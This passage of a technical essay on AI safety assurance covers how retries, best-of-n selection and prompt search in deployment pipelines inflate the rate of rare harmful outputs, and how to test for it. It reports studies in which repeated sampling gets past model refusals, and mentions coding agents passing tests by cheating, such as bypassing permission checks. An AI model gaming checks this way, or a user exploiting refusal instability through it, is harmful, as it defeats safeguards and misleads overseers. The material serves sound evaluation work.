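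If a company instead hired one consultant at random and chose among eight of that person's proposals at each step, the chance that it had hired a fraud would still be 1 percent, because selection can't replace the consultant, though it can make an honest one's work look worse. To match the model, the company would have to replace the consultant before every proposal with a random one whose past work was identical to the project so far. The defence is correct for that strange arrangement but doesn't cover working with one person.

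### Discarding requests for help

To remedy imitation errors, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the minimum-taking one from the first section, which asks for help when its models disagree. The remedy depends on this option to ask for help, much as an unsure doctor can refer a patient to a specialist. As long as the true demonstrator is among the imitator's top models, any system within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within the same budget of the demonstrator.

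But a pipeline may treat a request for help as a failed call and retry until it gets an answer. As noted earlier, this multiplies the probability of every other output by 1/(1 − θ), where θ is the probability of asking for help. The table shows how far an action's probability can then exceed the demonstrator's in a single step.

| Chance of asking for help, θ | Limit if the demonstrator answers, 1 + θ | Limit if the pipeline discards requests, 1/(1 − θ) |
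|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.99 | 100 |

Suppose an imitator of a doctor has two top models. The correct one gives drug A a probability of 99 percent, drug B 0.9 percent and a dangerous dose 0.1 percent. The other gives drug A 0 percent, drug B 99.9 percent and the dangerous dose 0.1 percent. The imitator chooses each treatment with the lower of its two probabilities, which is 0 for drug A, 0.9 percent for drug B and 0.1 percent for the dangerous dose, and asks for help the remaining 99 percent of the time. If the doctor answers these requests, the patient receives the dangerous dose about 0.2 percent of the time. If the pipeline instead retries until the imitator chooses a treatment, the patient receives the dangerous dose 10 percent of the time and never receives drug A, the doctor's usual choice. This happens because retrying discards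 the requests and leaves only the treatments that both models consider possible, which the doctor rarely chooses in this case.

The damage grows with the length of the task. Over ten steps with θ at 50 percent, the limit is 58 times the demonstrator's probability if the demonstrator answers the requests and 1,024 times if the pipeline discards them. The imitator also learns only from the demonstrator's answers, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's proof that requests become rare depends on those answers. With retries, the two models would still disagree about the next patient with the same condition. The bound on bad events then fails, because it needs both the answers and the decline in requests.

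The consensus method of Kalai and colleagues has a similar trade-off between risk and abstention. Let Z be the probability that one round accepts an output, which measures how far the models overlap. With Z at 1 percent and a limit of ten rounds, the method abstains 90 percent of the time, and its risk is at most 10 times the average risk of the safest models. With no limit on rounds, it never abstains, and the bound rises to 1/Z, or 100 times that average. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method offers a better trade-off between worst-case risk and abstention, so no other way of forcing an answer would lower the worst-case risk.

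No such theorem covers ordinary language models, but retrying whenever one answers "ask a human" raises the probability of its other answers by the same factor. Monitoring may not reveal this if the requests are concentrated in hard cases. Suppose a model asks for help 99 percent of the time in one case out of a hundred, and never in the rest. It asks in about 1 percent of calls overall, and the factor calculated from that average is only 1.01, but in the hard cases retrying makes every other answer a hundred times as likely. To avoid this, the pipeline has to treat a request for help as a final output and pass it to someone who can answer.

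## How to measure and state the guarantee of a pipeline

Using any of these bounds requires knowing how often a single call goes wrong and how strongly the pipeline selects. Engineers can often work out the selection strength from the code. The single-call rate has to come from tests, but most safety benchmarks send each prompt only one to three times.

### What a few samples per prompt miss

Suppose a model misbehaves on a prompt 5 percent of the time, as in the mole example. A test that samples the prompt three times misses the problem 86 percent of the time, but a user who regenerates twenty times will probably see it.

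Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, looked for such prompts by testing GPT-4o and three smaller open models on roughly 225 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024. With three samples at temperature 0, the least random setting, 81.7 percent of prompt-model pairs showed no failure. With up to 100 samples, many prompts that had looked safe failed occasionally, and most estimates of the failure rate settled only after 20 to 50 samples.

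*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), a companion paper, used the same four models and about 90 prompts. Two models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 with three samples per prompt, but failed 19.5 and 7.8 percent of the time with 100 samples. The number of samples cannot explain most of this gap, because extra samples make an average more precise without changing its expected value. The three-sample test gives half marks for not refusing clearly, and Gemma's 100-sample results would score about 0.88 on that scale. If only harmful answers count as failures, the two models' 100-sample failure rates fall to 5.4 and 1.3 percent.

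Deep sampling is still necessary for a pipeline, because an average failure rate does not show how failures are spread across prompts. A 5 percent rate could mean that one prompt in twenty always fails or that every prompt fails occasionally, and regeneration raises the risk only in the second case.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label varied across the 20 answers for 18 to 28 percent of requests, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single sample disagreed with the majority label on about 7.5 percent of requests. With the temperature fixed, this rate was 1.3 percent at temperature 0 and 9.7 percent at temperature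 1. Some of the instability came from the judge. For Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0, the label changed on 81 requests, and at least 9 of these had received five identical answers.

The majority label is the wrong standard for a pipeline that selects. It counts a request as refused if the model refuses 19 times out of 20, although a persistent user will eventually get help. Larsen found that 454 pairings of request and model, about 13 percent of the total, each produced at least one full compliance. For half of these, a user would need two tries or fewer on average. That figure includes requests that the models usually complied with, so it overstates how easily persistence defeats a firm refusal.

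More recent models have the same problem with correctness. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four variants, and sampled six answers to each. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but their chance of answering all four variants in a group correctly four times each averaged 85.8 percent. Across all models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

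Selection among repeated answers can change the result only for questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model in the main comparison, was right 68.7 percent of the time on one try. A selector choosing among four answers could raise that to 83.6 percent by picking a right answer whenever there was one, or lower it to 52.6 percent by picking a wrong answer whenever there was one. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest model, the range is only 97.5 to 97.9 percent, because nearly all its errors are consistent across tries. These error rates do not apply to ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong.

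### How many clean tests a promise needs

For rare harms, even 100 samples per prompt are far too few. If the true rate of bad outputs is r, then N independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. A tester who sees no failures can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that

$$r \;\le\; 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{N}.$$

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work on networks, uses it to plan a few hundred runs per condition to show that damage occurs less than 1 percent of the time. At 90 percent confidence, the numerator falls from 3 to 2.3, so *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests systems trained by reinforcement learning, needs about 45 clean runs to certify a failure rate of at most 5 percent.

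Suppose a company wants to promise at most one bad delivery in 10,000, and its pipeline has a selection factor of 60, like the chat app described earlier. If it tests single calls, it must show that at most one call in 600,000 is bad, which takes 1.8 million clean calls. If it tests the whole pipeline, 30,000 clean deliveries are enough. Each delivery may use up to 60 calls, so testing the pipeline can also require 1.8 million calls, but reviewers have to judge only 30,000 outputs.

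A single failure among the 30,000 deliveries would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. The company might then adjust the prompt and test again, which turns the safety test into the check in a retry loop. If the true rate stays at one in 10,000, each round of 30,000 tests has a 5 percent chance of showing no failures, and the chance that at least one of ten rounds does so is 40 percent. To allow for testing up to ten versions, the company would need to plan from the start for about 53,000 tests without a failure on the version it ships.

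When a published result is zero, readers need to know what was counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined examples from several developers. An OpenAI result covered repeated runs of a single task, an Anthropic result was a count of tasks with 30 attempts each, and a report on Google's Gemini gave a count of tasks with 5 to 30 attempts. Thirty failed attempts at one task are evidence about persistence on that task, but not thirty independent tests of ordinary use. A reported 0 percent may also be rounded.

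#### Harms that take several steps

When a harm takes several stages, how much a clean test record guarantees depends on how much progress the agent keeps after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider an agent that is started ten times at each of four stages of a dangerous task and fails every time. They calculate how many further attempts the agent can make while its chance of completing the task stays below 1 percent, with 97.5 percent confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it can make 169 attempts at individual stages. If it keeps each stage it has completed, it can make only 10.

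Coding agents often resemble the second case, because their files remain after a failed attempt. The calculation also assumes that nothing in the agent's history makes a stage easier than it was in the test. The test does not check this, and a retry that includes an error message may make the stage easier.

### What end-to-end tests buy and what they miss

A test of the whole pipeline measures the effect of selection, so nobody has to assume the worst case. If the scorer rejects most harmful outputs, the test result reflects that. Such a test also covers pipelines that merge several drafts or put error messages into the next prompt, where the n-fold ceiling does not apply.

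The test covers only the selection that happens during it. In the example, the factor of 60 includes the user's choice of the best of three displayed answers. If testers look at only one displayed answer per task, the test leaves out that choice, and the company would need 90,000 clean answers to make the same promise.

The result is also an average over the prompts in the test. If one customer request in 100,000 always triggers the harm, the average is still well within the promise. 30,000 tests have only a 26 percent chance of including such a request, but a prompt search could still find one.

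Reviewers also miss some harms. If they catch only half of the bad outputs, the company needs 60,000 clean tests instead of 30,000. The company has to measure this detection rate on delivered outputs, because the pipeline has already removed the failures that are easiest to spot. If reviewers catch 90 percent of bad outputs from single calls but only 20 percent of those that passed the pipeline's own check, the company needs 150,000 clean tests. If reviewers only rerun the pipeline's check, they will catch nothing, however many outputs they test.

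Reviewers may also see kinds of failure that never came up in testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper bounds on the chance of such failures and checks them in simulated evaluations that draw 3,000 sessions at a time from a set of 4,961. A simple estimate divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 15 types each appeared once in 3,000 sessions, the chance that the next session shows a new type is about 15/3,000, or 0.5 percent. The estimate leaves out harms that nobody would recognize.

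### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A test of 1,000 queries is unlikely to include one as dangerous as the worst of the next 100,000, but it may show how quickly the highest risk grows with the number of queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds with the harmful behaviour. They can often calculate this from the probabilities the model gives to a particular harmful text, so they can detect a small risk from a query even if the model never writes that text.

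Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that at the dangerous end,

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-c},$$

where C and c are positive constants that they estimate from the ten highest values in the test. For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one query in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will produce the harm about once in 460 answers, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. Someone who sent that last query twenty times would have a 29 percent chance of success.

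In tests on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Of these forecasts, 72 percent were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34 percent were too low. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

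The method assumes that later queries resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study users who adapt their queries to the model's answers, as a prompt search does automatically. They also did not test deployments more than a thousand times as large as the evaluation. For a pipeline with checks and retries, a tester would also have to run each query many times, because no single set of model probabilities describes the delivered output. The method is therefore most useful for finding risky queries early, and it cannot replace the clean tests needed to support a guarantee.

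### How privacy research charges for repetition

Researchers in differential privacy already account for hidden repetition in their guarantees. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. Developers often train a model many times with different settings and keep the best run, and that choice can reveal private information. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) gives an example with a simple classifier and 40 data points. Adding eight outliers changed which setting worked best, so anyone who saw the chosen setting could infer whether the outliers were in the data.

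*Private Selection from Private Candidates* (Liu and Talwar, 2018) proved bounds on how much such choices can weaken the privacy guarantee, and Papernot and Steinke improved one of them. The table assumes that each run is ε-differentially private.

| What the developer keeps | Guarantee for the whole procedure | Largest factor when ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A single run | ε | 1.1 |
| The best of exactly 100 runs | 100ε | 22,000 |
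| The first run that passes a fixed threshold | 2ε | 1.2 |
| The best of a random number of runs (geometric distribution) | 3ε | 1.3 |
| The best of a random number of runs (logarithmic distribution) | 2ε | 1.2 |

The second row is so high because of low-scoring outputs. The lowest-scoring output is selected only if all 100 runs produce it, so if one person's record makes it e^ε times as likely in each run, it becomes e^(100ε) times as likely to be selected. When the number of runs is random, the procedure sometimes stops after one run. The lowest-scoring output then needs to appear only once to be selected, and the probability of that changes by a factor of only e^ε. The third row follows from the retry formula μ(y)/p, because the numerator and the denominator can each change by a factor of at most e^ε.

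Papernot and Steinke's general bound is (2 + η)ε, where η describes how the number of runs varies. A lower η protects privacy better but makes the procedure more likely to stop after very few runs. *Private Selection with Heterogeneous Sensitivities* (2025) still lists random stopping as one of two main approaches to private selection when some candidates' scores depend more on the data than others do.

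The same mathematics would apply to imitation if the imitator's probability for every output were within a factor of e^ε of the human's. After either kind of selection, the imitator would then stay within a factor of e^(2ε) or e^(3ε) of a human whose work had gone through the same process. But this is the weaker standard of the previous section. Random stopping does not help when the selected imitator is compared with a single human answer. If the number of runs averages 100, a rare harm that always gets the top score still becomes about 100 times as likely.

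Ordinary training does not provide the starting assumption either. If the imitator sometimes does something the human never would, no finite ε describes the difference. Papernot and Steinke's bounds also require the developer to fix the list of candidates in advance, so they do not cover searches in which each new prompt depends on earlier results.

Their advice on reporting does apply here. When the bound for the whole procedure is too weak to be useful by itself, they suggest publishing it with the bound for a single run, so that readers can see how much selection weakened the bound.

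### A model statement

The table applies this advice to an invented coding agent that fixes bugs. "Developer" means the company that trained the model, and "app builder" means the company that built the agent around it.

| Item | Statement for the coding agent | Who can know it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad event | The user keeps a code change that switches off or bypasses a login or permission check, as flagged by a fixed scanner and confirmed by a person | App builder |
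| Single-call bound | At most 1 in 100,000, with 95% confidence (no cases in 300,000 calls) | Developer or app builder, using the prompts below |
| Prompts covered | Version 12 of the agent's instructions, with bug reports drawn at random from customers' requests | App builder |
| Largest number of draws | 5 attempts until the tests pass × 3 parallel solutions × 2 results shown to the user = 30 | App builder for the first two, user for the third |
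| Bound from counting draws | At most 3 bad changes kept per 10,000 tasks | Anyone who has the two numbers above |
| Bound from whole-pipeline tests | At most 1 in 10,000 results shown (no cases in 30,000), so at most 2 in 10,000 tasks after the user's choice | App builder |
| Feedback to prompt search | The search ended before the tests began and never used the test tasks | App builder |
| What voids the statement | A new model, new instructions, a higher cap, error messages in retry prompts, merged solutions, a third result for the user, or use of the test results to choose a version | Developer for changes to the model, app builder for most of the rest |

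The single-call bound covers everything that happens inside the developer's service, including hidden drafts, as long as the developer does not change the service. The app builder can then multiply this bound by the number of draws, because each retry sends the original prompt again. If retries included error messages, the app builder would have to test those prompts too, or rely only on the whole-pipeline tests.

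The guarantee holds no matter what the prompt search learned before the tests, because the tests are run on the prompt it found. But each bound has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so an app builder who relies on both can be only 90 percent confident that both are right. The guarantee is also an average over tasks, so it may not hold for a customer whose bug reports are unusual.

### Keeping the statement true

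**Capping and logging retries.** A cap is easy to enforce in code, but it leaves some tasks unfinished. If each call has a 10 percent chance of passing, a cap of 5 calls leaves 59 percent of tasks unfinished, and a cap of 20 leaves 12 percent. The log should record the number of calls, the prompt version and which result the user kept. Storing the discarded outputs would help investigators but create a privacy risk, because the outputs may contain customers' code.

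If the agent makes one attempt and reports failures to a person instead of retrying, retries no longer multiply the risk, and any output that requests help reaches someone who can answer it. However, if 100 of 1,000 daily tasks fail on the first call and each takes 15 minutes, staff have 25 extra hours of work a day. Allowing three attempts before a report would reduce that work and keep the risk multiplier from retries at 3. This compromise is probably best for most teams, because it sends people the hardest tasks, where a passing result is most likely to be a cheat.

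**Held-out checks.** The app builder can run extra tests whose results never affect which output or prompt it keeps. These tests estimate the quality of delivered work, but only if the team doesn't use them to improve that work. If the agent retries after a held-out test fails, that test becomes part of the selection. The team can safely block the failed output without retrying, but it then needs another test to measure the quality of the outputs it still delivers. It must also keep the test cases out of the agent's instructions, because Gallego found that they can leak into them.

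A team that wants to learn from its safety tests can pay for the information with more tests. By the same count as in Gallego's bound, k yes-or-no answers allow at most 2ᵏ final versions, so the number of clean tests needed to promise a rate r with 95 percent confidence is

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 20 + k\ln 2}{r}.$$

For a promise of one in 10,000, each answer adds about 7,000 tests, so ten answers raise the requirement from 30,000 to about 99,000.

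**Limits on feedback to a search.** An app builder can limit how much a prompt search adds to the risk by telling the optimizer only which of two prompts scored higher. But methods such as GEPA rely on detailed feedback to improve prompts quickly, so with this limit the search will take longer or find a worse prompt. The final prompt still needs its own tests.

### Passing the numbers on

Nobody sees every layer of the pipeline. The developer can measure single calls and knows how many drafts its service generates for each one. It receives the app's requests but cannot tell which answers the app discards. The app builder knows the prompts, the caps and the checks, but may not hear about a change inside the developer's service. Only the user knows about the answers they rejected in another app or the requests they rephrased in a new chat.

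The developer could therefore publish its single-call results with the number of tests run, and announce any change that affects those results. The app builder could add its own caps and whole-pipeline tests, then show users the resulting bound and how many results it covers. A user who forwards an answer would have to say how many others they rejected, because the recipient has no other way to find out.
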